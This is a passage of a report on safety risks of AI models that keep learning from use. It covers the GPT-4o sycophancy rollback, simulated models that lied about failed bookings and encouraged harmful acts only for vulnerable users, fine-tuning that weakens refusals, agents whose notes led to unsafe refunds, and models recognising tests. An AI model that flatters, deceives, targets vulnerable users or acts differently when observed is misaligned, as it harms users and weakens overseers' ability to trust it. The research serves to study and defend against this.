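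The 28% rise is only 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies. But users gave the most hearts to the version with the most obvious trick, and researchers found the repeated goodbyes by reading its replies. Cursor's claim is reasonable for tricks that users can see and dislike, if the supplier counts their dislike, but it doesn't hold for tricks that users enjoy or can't detect.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

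The best-known case of a model that pleased its users too much came from a planned update to ChatGPT. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and had trained and tested each one before release. This was periodic retraining, so the episode doesn't show what happens when a model changes every few hours.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. None of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy, meaning flattering users or agreeing with them when they are wrong. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because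 of the positive signals from users.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Staff monitored the new version over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Besides flattering people, ChatGPT was validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It published a short explanation on Tuesday and the longer account on Friday 2 May.

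OpenAI's short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Its longer account is more cautious, and gives as an early assessment that the changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, may together have tipped the model towards sycophancy. OpenAI believes that the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI reports no experiment that removed only the thumbs signal, so we can't tell from this episode how much that signal did by itself.

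*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, covers the same period. The Decoder summarises its findings in *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*. One candidate model, known inside OpenAI as HH, won its A/B tests because people came back to it more often. The team responsible for the model's tone warned that HH was too sycophantic, but managers approved it. OpenAI, however, says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. The accounts differ on how clear the warning was, but in both, people noticed something the measurements had missed.

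The investigation also found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. Not all of these cases were linked to the April update, and the version that OpenAI restored also had problems with sycophancy.

OpenAI could reverse the change quickly because it was abrupt and the old version was still available. A supplier that updates its model every five hours would have released 19 versions in the four days between OpenAI's release and its rollback. If each version had been slightly more flattering than the one before, each change might have seemed too small to reverse.

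### Manipulation aimed at a few users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had already shown in simulation that training on approval could produce behaviour worse than flattery. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing users. After each round, the updated model had new conversations and learned from the new ratings.

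When a travel booking failed, the model learned to tell the user it had succeeded. In therapy-style chats, it learned to encourage violence or drug use if the user wanted to hear that. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds. Results were similar for Google's Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion weights.

In these tests every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic. The researchers therefore changed the therapy chats so that 98% of users approved of sound advice and only 2% approved of harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise the 2% from background details in the conversation, and it gave them harmful encouragement while giving everyone else sound advice.

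To see why training favours this, suppose that most users approve of 80% of honest replies but only 40% of replies that encourage something harmful, while vulnerable users approve of 30% of the honest replies and 95% of the harmful ones.

| Model's behaviour | Approval from the 98% | Approval from the vulnerable 2% | Average approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 80% | 30% | 79.0% |
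| Encourages everyone | 40% | 95% | 41.1% |
| Encourages only vulnerable users | 80% | 95% | 80.3% |

Average approval is highest when the model gives harmful replies only to users who will approve of them. In a million conversations, 20,000 harmful replies would bring 13,000 extra approvals. The share of users who disapprove would fall from 21% to 19.7%, a relative fall of 6%. That is about twice the fall in dissatisfied messages that Cursor reported as an improvement to Composer, although the two measures aren't directly comparable. The harmful version would win an A/B test that measured only approval. A reviewer who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none of the harmful replies.

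Williams and colleagues had limited success in preventing the behaviour. Adding ordinary safety data, up to three-quarters of the training set, hardly reduced the harm. It did improve the models' scores on standard safety tests, which could give a supplier false confidence. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations before training often worked better. But when this filter removed conversations in which the booking model lied about failed bookings, the model began to steer users away from travelling, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

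Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed the problem. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored no differently from the original model. Most test questions don't contain the personal details that trigger the behaviour.

The experiment shows that this kind of training can find and exploit such users if they exist. It can't show how common they are, because language models simulated every user, following the researchers' instructions. The experiment also used only the users' ratings as a reward, whereas commercial developers combine several signals. The Claude ratings are evidence that some real people approve of conversations that mislead them.

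### How training amplifies a small preference

A theoretical paper explains when training on people's preferences makes a model more sycophantic. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from a standard result about training that maximises reward while keeping the model close to the original:

new probability of a reply = old probability × e^(β × reward) / *Z*

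Here β is how strongly training favours replies with higher rewards, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the original model agrees with it 20% of the time. If agreeing replies earn a reward of 1 and corrections earn 0, agreement rises to 40% when β is 1 and to 65% when β is 2. If the rewards are swapped, agreement falls to 8% when β is 1 and to 3% when β is 2. Whether training makes the model more or less sycophantic therefore depends on which kind of reply the reward favours.

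The model's initial rate of agreement also matters. A model that at first agrees only once in 1,000 times would still agree in fewer than 1% of cases when β is 2. But a supplier that updates its model repeatedly could lose this protection if it limited only the change from each version to the next. If every release raised the odds of agreement by a tenth, the odds would rise from one in 1,000 to about even after 73 releases, which would take 15 days at one release every five hours. Limiting each version's change from a fixed original instead would restrain this drift.

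To see how often rewards favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken belief or challenge to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that gave the correct answer, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. Agreeing replies scored higher on average for 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers generated several replies to each of these questions and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy increased with the number of replies, but it decreased for the other questions.

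### What real ratings contain

These results don't settle how biased people's own judgements are. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) looked for this bias in three large collections of human choices between replies. They separated cases where the user's claim was valid from cases where it wasn't, because agreeing with someone who is right isn't sycophantic. Each gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable reply, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

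| Collection | Who chose | Gap overall | Gap for invalid moral or personal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers in the role of users | 10.6 points | 3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users of an open website | 8.6 points | 23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 1.5 points | −2.3 points |

Overall, the preference for agreement is weak, and much of it comes from cases where agreement was appropriate. This suggests that people don't simply reward flattery, and that a model trained on their choices won't necessarily become a flatterer. But the preference was strongest when real users judged replies to mistaken moral or personal claims. A supplier that looks only at the overall figure could miss a strong bias in the conversations where bad advice may do the most harm.

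Shapira and colleagues suspect that people are more biased when they judge replies to their own prompts, because they share any mistaken beliefs the prompts contain. If so, feedback from users is especially risky, since users almost always judge replies to their own prompts. The Chatbot Arena result fits this idea, but the three collections differ in too many other ways for a comparison between them to test it.

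Replacing users with an automated judge, as Shopify does, may not remove the bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model to write scoring rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. One rubric rewarded replies that avoided contentious corrections even when the user was wrong. The researchers then trained a small model with 20 such rubrics and, for comparison, with 20 that favoured the opposite values. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the first set and 36.9% with the second. The difference is modest, and the researchers had chosen values likely to produce it. Values chosen at random had mixed effects.

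A system with frozen weights can also become too agreeable. When the researchers put a short profile of the user directly before a question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of seven percentage points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Suppliers that store notes about each user should therefore check whether the notes make the model more agreeable, even if they never change its weights.

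### Raising the reward by changing the users

A model can also gain approval by influencing what users do. In one setting that Williams and colleagues tested, which they concede was unrealistic, simulated users were unsure whether to try something harmful. Those who tried it had a good experience and gave higher ratings later in the conversation. The model learned to leave out the risks, so more users tried the harmful thing and the model's reward rose.

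There is evidence that real people's attitudes change too. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* describes a study in Science with 2,405 participants. A single exchange with a sycophantic model made people up to 28% less willing to apologise or resolve a conflict. Participants also preferred such models. According to ScienceAlert's *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated*, a more neutral delivery of the same content made no difference. People who have become surer that they're right will probably give a lower rating to the next model that disagrees with them, although the study doesn't appear to have tested this.

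What a model learns also depends on which users stay. Suppose 50 users like flattery and approve of 90% of a model's replies, while 50 others dislike it and approve of 50%. Average approval is 70%. If half of those who dislike flattery leave, it rises to almost 77%, though the model hasn't changed and a quarter of its users have gone. The next update will then be based mostly on feedback from users who like flattery. A supplier would need to track who leaves, as well as how the remaining users rate the model.

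This can happen even if training rewards only the next reaction. Rewarding a model for reactions much later in a relationship could encourage more deliberate influence. Williams and colleagues tried rewarding conversations of up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harm, but they think unstable training explains that result.

Users can also give dishonest feedback. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that a single ordinary user's feedback can change a model's behaviour for everyone.

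### Later outcomes, several rewards and expert review

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said that it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Basing rewards on later results can remove some bad incentives. If the shop's assistant earned its reward only when the refund reached the customer's account, a false assurance would earn it no reward. But if the refund took ten days, a supplier releasing a version every five hours would have released 48 more versions by then. It would have fewer results to learn from, and they would come from a model it no longer used.

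Users' later opinions are also less useful than later facts, because opinions can reveal advice that people came to regret but not false beliefs that they still hold. Return visits are a poor substitute, since they reportedly made HH look like the best candidate. It is safer to reward a model for a later fact, such as a payment that arrived or code that still works after a month, but much personal advice produces no such fact.

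A model trained on several rewards can't succeed by pleasing users alone, but the result depends on how the supplier combines them. At Meta, the version that gave hearts a weight of 0.1 lost only 4% in helpfulness and showed no obvious trick. However, each reward graded its own set of prompts, so the helpfulness reward didn't penalise needless goodbyes on the prompts graded for hearts. Han and colleagues suggest counting hearts only when a reply also has a high helpfulness score. They used a separate safety reward to protect justified refusals, because users rarely gave hearts to refusals and filtering the data barely helped. OpenAI's experience suggests that adding a signal can weaken the others, so a supplier should retest the whole combination whenever it adds one.

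Shapira and colleagues propose a more precise correction, which subtracts a penalty λ whenever a reply agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is

λ = (1/β) × log(*m*₁ / *m*₀)

where *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the averages of e^(β × reward) for agreeing and correcting replies. If the formula gives a negative number, no penalty is necessary. In the example above, λ is 1, which cancels the advantage of agreeing. The method needs a reliable way to detect both false beliefs and agreement with them. That may be possible for facts such as dates and sums, but it is much harder for a dispute between friends in which the model has heard only one side. The researchers haven't tested the correction in a full training run.

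Experts can judge things that neither users nor formulas capture, and OpenAI's testers did notice that something was wrong. Using experts' grades as rewards has another advantage, because a model usually knows nothing about the expert who will grade it. It therefore can't adapt to that person's weaknesses, as it can with a user who has told it about her life.

A few clear judgements can also outweigh many mild preferences. Suppose people prefer the agreeing reply 60% of the time in nine out of ten comparisons, and choose the correction 99% of the time in the tenth. A standard reward model works with log-odds. The log-odds of preferring the agreeing reply are 0.41 in each of the first nine comparisons and −4.6 in the tenth. These add up to about −0.9, so the reward favours correction on average. Experts could supply such clear judgements for cases where users are likely to be wrong.

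But experts are expensive, and they will miss rare harms if they read conversations at random. They would do better to focus on conversations where approval has risen sharply or the user seems vulnerable. They also could not study every version of a model that changes several times a day. OpenAI has said it will now block a release over concerns about the model's behaviour even when the A/B tests look good, which requires giving experts time to form an opinion.

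A supplier can also learn from reactions without using them as the reward. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so the supplier can send that conversation to an expert, who decides what the right answer was. Shopify already uses merchants' conversations in a similar way. Users won't complain about harmful advice that pleases them, so the expert also needs to see some conversations that users rated highly.

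## Can learning from harmless work weaken safety training?

A supplier can reward only the right behaviour and still end up with a less safe model. Suppose the shop's refund assistant trains on 5,000 conversations that experts have approved. In nearly all of them, a customer asks for something reasonable and the assistant provides it. The assistant gets better at refunds, but it may also become more willing to help the rare customer who wants a fake receipt, even though nobody in the training data asked for one.

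### How one lesson disturbs another

Refusals depend on some of the same weights as skill with refunds, so training on one can change the other. Let *g*_task be the direction of change in the weights that raises the model's error on refund conversations fastest, and let *g*_safe be the same for harmful requests that it should refuse. Training takes a small step, of size η, against *g*_task. The error on harmful requests then changes by about

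−η (*g*_task · *g*_safe)

If the two directions broadly agree, the product in brackets is positive, and learning about refunds also improves refusals. If they conflict, the product is negative and refusals get worse.

A supplier can avoid the conflict by leaving out the part of each training step that would affect refusals. Suppose a model has only two weights, training on refunds would move them by 3 and 4 units, and only the first affects refusals. Freezing the first weight protects refusals completely. But the improvement on refunds is proportional to the sum of the squares of the moves, so it falls from 25 to 16, a loss of more than a third. A real model has billions of weights, which leaves far more ways to learn about refunds without affecting refusals.

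Researchers have several explanations for the conflict. One is that ordinary examples reward doing what the user asks, which is the opposite of refusing. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *SafeAnchor*, cite evidence that safety training mostly changes the first few words of a reply, where a refusal begins, so further training has little to undo. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, argue that pretraining text outweighs the safety examples so heavily that further training tends to pull a model back towards its earlier behaviour. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) describes a "safe basin", a region of weight settings that fine-tuning can leave when the best weights for the task lie outside it. If the basin has a sharp edge, as Bach and colleagues think, a model could pass its safety tests for many updates and then suddenly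 fail.

### The 2023 finding

Much of the later work builds on an experiment by Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca, a public dataset of ordinary instructions and answers. They then gave each model 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 grade the answers for harm on a five-point scale.

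Before fine-tuning, 5.5% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's 330 answers got the worst grade. After one pass through Alpaca, 31.8% did. Llama-2's share rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. Dolly, another harmless collection, had a somewhat smaller effect on both models. Some kinds of request, including fraud and malware, were consistently more affected than others.

Qi and colleagues also mixed examples of good refusals into Alpaca. With 500 examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate was 19.7%, so the mixture prevented less than half of the increase caused by fine-tuning. With 1,000, the rate was 22.1%, a difference of about eight requests, which could be due to chance.

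The harm depends heavily on which harmless examples the model is trained on. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) cites an experiment in which a model complied with 13% of harmful requests after training on 100 random harmless examples, and with over 70% after training on the 100 that researchers expected to do the most damage. Standard filters struggle to find such examples because their text contains nothing harmful.

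### One round of training, with and without protection

In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) treat the loss of refusals as catastrophic forgetting and borrow remedies from continual learning. They trained Llama-2-7B for safety on 10,000 examples, then fine-tuned it on one ordinary task. The table shows how often the resulting model gave unsafe answers to harmful requests and how well it did the new task.

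| Method | Maths: unsafe | Maths: solved | Code: unsafe | Code: solved | Film reviews: unsafe | Film reviews: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 66.0% | 24.8% | 46.4% | 20.7% | 6.2% | 95.4% |
| Replay with stored predictions | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.5% | 18.9% | 0.7% | 94.4% |
| Removing the conflicting part of each step | 0.9% | 22.6% | 0.4% | 20.7% | 1.6% | 95.4% |
| Penalising changes to important weights | 44.8% | 23.8% | 8.7% | 8.5% | 1.6% | 92.2% |

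Replay with stored predictions, known as dark experience replay, keeps a few safety prompts together with the scores that the safe model gave to each possible next token. Training then minimises

task error + λ × (difference between new and stored scores)²

where λ sets how much the old behaviour counts. For maths, 250 stored prompts were enough, one for every 20 new examples. The cost was 14 fewer correct answers on a 500-question test. Removing the conflicting part of each step, as in the example with two weights, cost 11 correct answers in maths and nothing measurable on the other tasks.

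The remedies can also make a model too cautious. In separate runs, Alssum and colleagues made a tenth of the training data harmful. The model with stored predictions refused 14.4% of harmless requests that sounded risky, compared with 1.3% for the model with plain fine-tuning. The gap might be smaller with clean data.

The 66% figure is probably a poor guide to commercial models. The researchers started with a model that had no safety training and added a fairly small amount, whereas large developers do far more. They also tested only one round of training after the safety stage, so the experiment can't show whether losses accumulate over repeated rounds.

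### Several rounds in a row

Guo and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on medicine, then law, then programming, with 5,000 examples of each, and later added finance and science. They measured safety by averaging three percentage scores, for refusing harmful requests, truthfulness and freedom from bias.

| After training on | Plain fine-tuning | 10% safety data mixed in | SafeAnchor |
|---|---|---|---|
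| Nothing | 91.4 | 91.4 | 91.4 |
| Medicine | 78.3 | 82.5 | 89.8 |
| Law | 61.5 | 73.8 | 87.1 |
| Programming | 43.6 | 64.8 | 85.2 |
| Finance | 32.7 | 57.2 | 83.4 |
| Science | 24.9 | 50.9 | 81.6 |

SafeAnchor first identifies the directions of change in the weights that most affect safe behaviour, and finds that about eight per layer account for most of the effect. It then removes most of each training step's movement in those directions. After training on each subject, it tests the model on 200 harmful prompts and gives it a short refresher in safety training if refusals have fallen by more than 5% from their original level.

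After three subjects, the protected model scored 61.4 on the new tasks, compared with 62.7 for plain fine-tuning, and each training step took about 18% longer. Results were similar for Mistral-7B, whose safety score fell from 88.7 to 39.2 without protection and to 82.6 with it. Protection lowered its skill score by 1.5 points.

The reported size of the fall without protection calls for caution. A drop of 47.8 points in an average of three scores is 143 points in total, and lost refusals can account for at most 100. The scores for truthfulness and freedom from bias must therefore have fallen by at least 43 points between them, which is surprising after training on medicine and law. A starting average of 91.4 also requires a truthfulness score of at least 74, even if the other two scores were perfect, while the newer models that Bach and colleagues fine-tuned scored between about 38 and 50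 on the same benchmark. Different scoring methods might explain the gap. Until another group repeats the experiment, the finding of a steady decline is more credible than the exact size of the decline.

Bach and colleagues give independent evidence of a decline. They trained three newer models on general instructions, school maths, medical questions and reading comprehension, in that order. As a remedy, they measured how strongly each example would change the model's weights and kept only the 20% of each batch closest to the median. Each figure in the table is an average over the stages of training, so it doesn't show the model's final state.

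| Model | Unsafe, all data | Unsafe, random selection | Unsafe, median selection | Skill, all data | Skill, median selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7% | 31.1% | 10.2% | 59.1% | 60.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.2% | 31.9% | 18.3% | 46.5% | 46.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.6% | 11.8% | 6.0% | 54.2% | 58.1% |

Before this training, Qwen2.5-7B gave unsafe answers to 2.1% of harmful requests and Llama-3.1-8B to 3.2%. The remedy therefore prevented most of the damage to Qwen2.5 but left Llama several times less safe than it had been. It reduced the models' skill little or not at all, though it needed 51% more computing. Part of the benefit may come from training on less data, because selecting examples at random achieved between a fifth and a half of the improvement. Choosing the examples that moved the weights least produced even safer models, but they scored 0.8 to 1.9 points lower on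 the tasks.

The examples that moved the weights most tended to have a very short answer where the model would normally write several sentences. The shop could easily end up with such data if it trained its assistant to answer "approve" or "deny". If Bach and colleagues are right, training on full replies would do less damage, even if they taught the same refund policy.

### Evidence that the harm can be small

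*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) reports much milder effects. The researchers ran 80 fine-tuning experiments with four small models, five harmless data sets and four settings, then tested the fine-tuned models on 1,840 harmful questions. The number of unsafe answers generally rose during the first one or two passes through the data, then fell. By the fifth pass, when the models were usually best at their tasks, the two models with eight billion weights were about as safe as at the start. The model with four billion was safer, and only the smallest, with one billion, was less safe on average.

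One of their models was Llama-3.1-8B, which Bach and colleagues had found badly affected. The two teams used different training settings and test questions, and Bach and colleagues trained on several tasks in turn. Such differences make results in this field hard to compare. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) points out that most teams run each experiment once, with a single setting. Researchers disagree even about the effect of longer training. In *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), unsafe answers became more common with every further pass through the training data, though the rise was only mild for maths and code. Existing defences slowed the rise but didn't stop it.

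Automatic judges also make errors. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained a model to answer science questions with a single letter, it also answered harmful questions with single letters. The judge marked many of these replies as unsafe, although a single letter gives no harmful information. Alssum and colleagues used the same judge, but this error is unlikely to explain their maths result, because the maths data set teaches a model to write out its solutions.

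Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals, and several rounds can do more damage than one. But this doesn't always happen, and none of these experiments gives a reliable estimate of the effect on a particular product.

### When the weights stay frozen

Stored notes can't overwrite a model's safety training, but they can still make the model behave less safely.

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B three rounds of ordinary software repairs and had it keep notes on strategies that worked. With these notes, its refusal rate for harmful coding requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Reminding the agent that the notes were only for reference brought refusals back up to 66.9% and reduced the share that yielded working harmful code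 to 13.1%.

Another of their tests closely resembles the shop. They simulated 100 rounds of customer service with a different model and checked its behaviour every ten rounds. Its behaviour changed little until between rounds 50 and 60, when the agent granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then adopted the rule that refunds bring good ratings, and its rate of unsafe decisions jumped. A shop could lose a lot of money this way without the agent saying anything a test for harmful content would catch.

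Newer models vary widely in how they respond to such notes. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, tested 11 of them on 40 invented cases, apparently ten each in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case came with a history of past actions and feedback that made a bad shortcut look successful. In customer service, GPT-5.2 chose the unsafe action in every case with the history but never without it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose the unsafe action in any field. A reminder stopped GPT-5.2 from choosing it in sales but had no effect in customer service, and it made a few models slightly worse. Because the researchers wrote the histories to tempt the models, the results show which models can go wrong but not how often they do so in ordinary use.

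Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, let agents collect experience from harmless tasks on websites and in a simulated home, then gave them harmful tasks. To check whether longer prompts alone could explain the results, they also replaced the agents' notes from this experience with extra instructions of the same length. The table shows how often agents carried out the harmful tasks.

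| Model | Web, no notes | Web, own notes | Web, extra instructions | Home, no notes | Home, own notes | Home, extra instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% | 21.2% | 27.9% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% | 30.1% | 36.8% | 26.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% | 24.5% | 32.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% | 25.3% | 27.9% | 22.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% | 15.6% | 24.5% | 16.0% |

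Notes made every model less safe in both settings, while extra instructions mostly made little difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted all of the Shanghai laboratory's cases but became less safe here, so it doesn't resist all kinds of notes. Rates of unsafe behaviour rose early and stayed up, and giving GPT-4o more notes at a time made it less safe.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the unsafe behaviour to the content of the notes, which cover how to complete tasks but rarely when to stop. This seems right for most, but not all, of the cases they read closely. In the simulated home, 39% of the cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 became unsafe happened because the notes fixed formatting errors that had kept it from finishing tasks. In those cases, Claude may have been just as willing to act unsafely before it had the notes, but less able to.

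Storing refusals alongside the successes kept unsafe behaviour down. But GPT-4o then completed fewer ordinary web tasks, apparently because it refused some of them. The shop's assistant could similarly turn away honest customers whose requests resemble an earlier fraud.

### Flawed lessons that spread

Training a model on mistakes that users have accepted can also change its behaviour in other areas. Shao and colleagues recount that earlier researchers fine-tuned models on insecure code and found that the models then misbehaved in unrelated areas, an effect called emergent misalignment.

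Liu and colleagues looked for this effect in four open-weight models with 27 billion to 235 billion weights. They trained the models on wrong answers in medicine, maths or programming, then tested whether the models would contradict their own beliefs under pressure. Dishonesty rose in all four. Subtle errors were often as harmful as gross ones, which is a problem for suppliers because reviewers are more likely to miss subtle errors.

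The researchers then mixed wrong medical answers into clean, general instructions. With only 1% wrong answers, dishonesty was still about 30 percentage points higher than in the original model for Qwen3-235B and about 24 points higher for Seed-OSS-36B. They compared each result with the model before any fine-tuning, so the clean data may have caused part of the rise. Dishonesty fell as the share of wrong answers fell, so cleaning the data is worthwhile even if it isn't enough.

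Biased feedback had a similar effect. Models trained on conversations preferred by biased simulated users became more dishonest than models trained on those preferred by ordinary ones. The gap was smaller with a training method that learns from preferences than with one that only imitates the chosen replies. The training method may therefore matter as well as the data, but real users are less consistent than simulated ones.

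### Does a narrow job limit the harm?

Training a model for one job doesn't erase what it already knew. Cursor's Composer 2.5 is sold for writing code, but it probably keeps much of its general base model's knowledge of chemistry, finance and persuasion. Suppliers usually want to keep their models' general abilities, since these help with unusual requests. If a model becomes less likely to refuse harmful requests, users can draw on whatever abilities remain.

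The exception is a model that has lost its general abilities. The model whose one-letter answers confused the judge had been trained so narrowly that it could no longer give useful help with anything harmful. A tiny model that only sorts messages into refunds, complaints and questions would be safe for the same reason. A refund assistant can't lose that much of its general ability, because it has to write tactful letters.

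Limits on access are more useful than a narrow training set. If the shop's software lets the assistant look up only one customer's order and refund at most $100, a misbehaving assistant can do only limited damage, whatever it has learned. But a specialised model doesn't always have narrow access. Composer can read files and run commands on a programmer's computer, so if it began to refuse less often, that could matter more than the same change in a general chatbot that can only produce text.

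A narrow job is also easier to test, because the shop can list most of the decisions its assistant makes and check them against last month's disputes. But those checks would miss the damage in most of these experiments. The models improved at their work, and the damage appeared in their answers to unrelated questions.

Good behaviour can also spread beyond its training examples. In May 2026, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Teaching Claude Why* that they had trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. This almost eliminated the models' own misbehaviour in a test of fictional dilemmas. Training on cases similar to the test raised the test score but did not help in separate audits. A supplier that adds refusals to its training data should therefore vary them and include the reasons for refusing, instead of collecting prompts that look like its safety test.

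Developers can't rely on this method yet. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Jack Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change it only in narrow contexts. The two findings, both from Anthropic, are compatible because some kinds of training may carry over much better than others. But a small supplier that fine-tunes someone else's model can't assume that a few good examples will repair damage across all the model's abilities.

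### From laboratory to product

Commercial updates differ from these experiments in ways that could make them safer or less safe. In the laboratory, researchers usually switch subjects at each stage and train small models on answers from other sources, whereas Cursor trains a large model on one kind of work, using the model's own output. In Microsoft Research's experiment with games, training a model on its own answers preserved its ability to follow unrelated instructions, so such training might preserve refusals too.

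Shao and colleagues studied models that set themselves coding problems and learned from their own attempts, and found that safety declined gradually over 200 training steps. In one case, a short round of safety training afterwards raised the share of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%. However, unlike commercial models, that model had only been pretrained before the experiment, and such models normally have little safety training to lose.

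Shopify's daily retraining is closer to the laboratory experiments, because its model first learns by imitating repaired conversations. Its replay of old conversations will protect refusals only if those conversations include refusals. Few would need to be added, judging by Alssum and colleagues' 250 prompts. Mixing in ordinary safety examples worked only partly for Qi and Guo and their colleagues, so it would be better to store the original model's predictions as well. Those predictions also tie every later version to the original, whereas SafeAnchor's penalty applies only to changes from the previous version.

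The number of updates matters as much as the size of each one. With protection, Guo and colleagues' model lost about two points of safety per subject. Suppose a product updates its model every five hours, and each update does a hundredth as much damage, or 0.02 points. That makes about 1,750 updates a year. If they all push the model in the same direction, the total loss is 35 points. If the changes are random and partly cancel, the typical total change is 0.02 × √1,750, or less than one point.

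In the laboratory sequences, most of the losses added up, but a product that keeps doing the same work may lose little more after its early updates. Cursor and Shopify haven't published refusal rates before and after a long run of updates, so outsiders can't tell which of the two totals is more accurate.

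## How can a model that keeps changing be tested?

A supplier has to measure refusals to find out whether updates are weakening them, and each measurement describes only one version of the model. If a supplier tests a version thoroughly on 1 March and then releases an update every five hours, it will have released about 150 newer versions by 1 April. Each may differ too little from the one before it for anyone to notice.

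### How a safety test expires

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative makes this argument with an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot. Before release, testers confirm that CodeBot refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with exploiting known security flaws and writes secure code by default. These findings hold while its weights stay frozen, but if the weights change with use, the findings gradually go out of date, and nobody knows how quickly. The post describes three ways this could happen.

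In the first, CodeBot picks up a dangerous new ability from security researchers who discuss vulnerabilities for legitimate reasons. There is no direct evidence of this from a product that learns from use. The nearest evidence is an earlier study cited in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026), in which models regained knowledge that machine unlearning had suppressed, after further training on related material. Recovering suppressed knowledge is easier, however, than learning something new from users.

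In the second scenario, users object when CodeBot refuses, mostly with good reason, and CodeBot learns to give in. This scenario has the most support, though all of the evidence comes from laboratories. Peng and colleagues' smaller reward model usually undervalued justified refusals until the researchers corrected a few hundred unfair complaints. In several fine-tuning experiments, refusals weakened even though nobody had complained about them.

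In the third, CodeBot learns to recognise tests and behaves more cautiously in them. Models can already recognise tests. Anthropic has a method for translating a model's internal activity into text. Dubach's *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports that this method showed Claude registering a test on 26% of the problems in a well-known coding benchmark, compared with under 1% of real conversations. However, recognising a test doesn't always make a model look safer. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that often reason about how they are being graded respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in use, so the tests were useful for ranking them.

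None of this shows that learning from use teaches a model to recognise when it is being tested. A simpler problem, with better evidence, is that training changes a model's behaviour in the kinds of conversation users have, and tests that don't resemble those conversations can miss the change. Williams and colleagues' simulated therapist behaved badly with only 2% of users, and standard tests didn't detect this behaviour.

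### The next version can differ sharply

Bakman and colleagues prove the stronger result that no amount of testing a model's outputs can guarantee how it will behave after its next update. A network with only two weights shows why. It multiplies its input by the first weight and then by the second. The output equals the input whether the weights are 1 and 1 or 10 and 0.1, so no test of outputs can tell the two networks apart.

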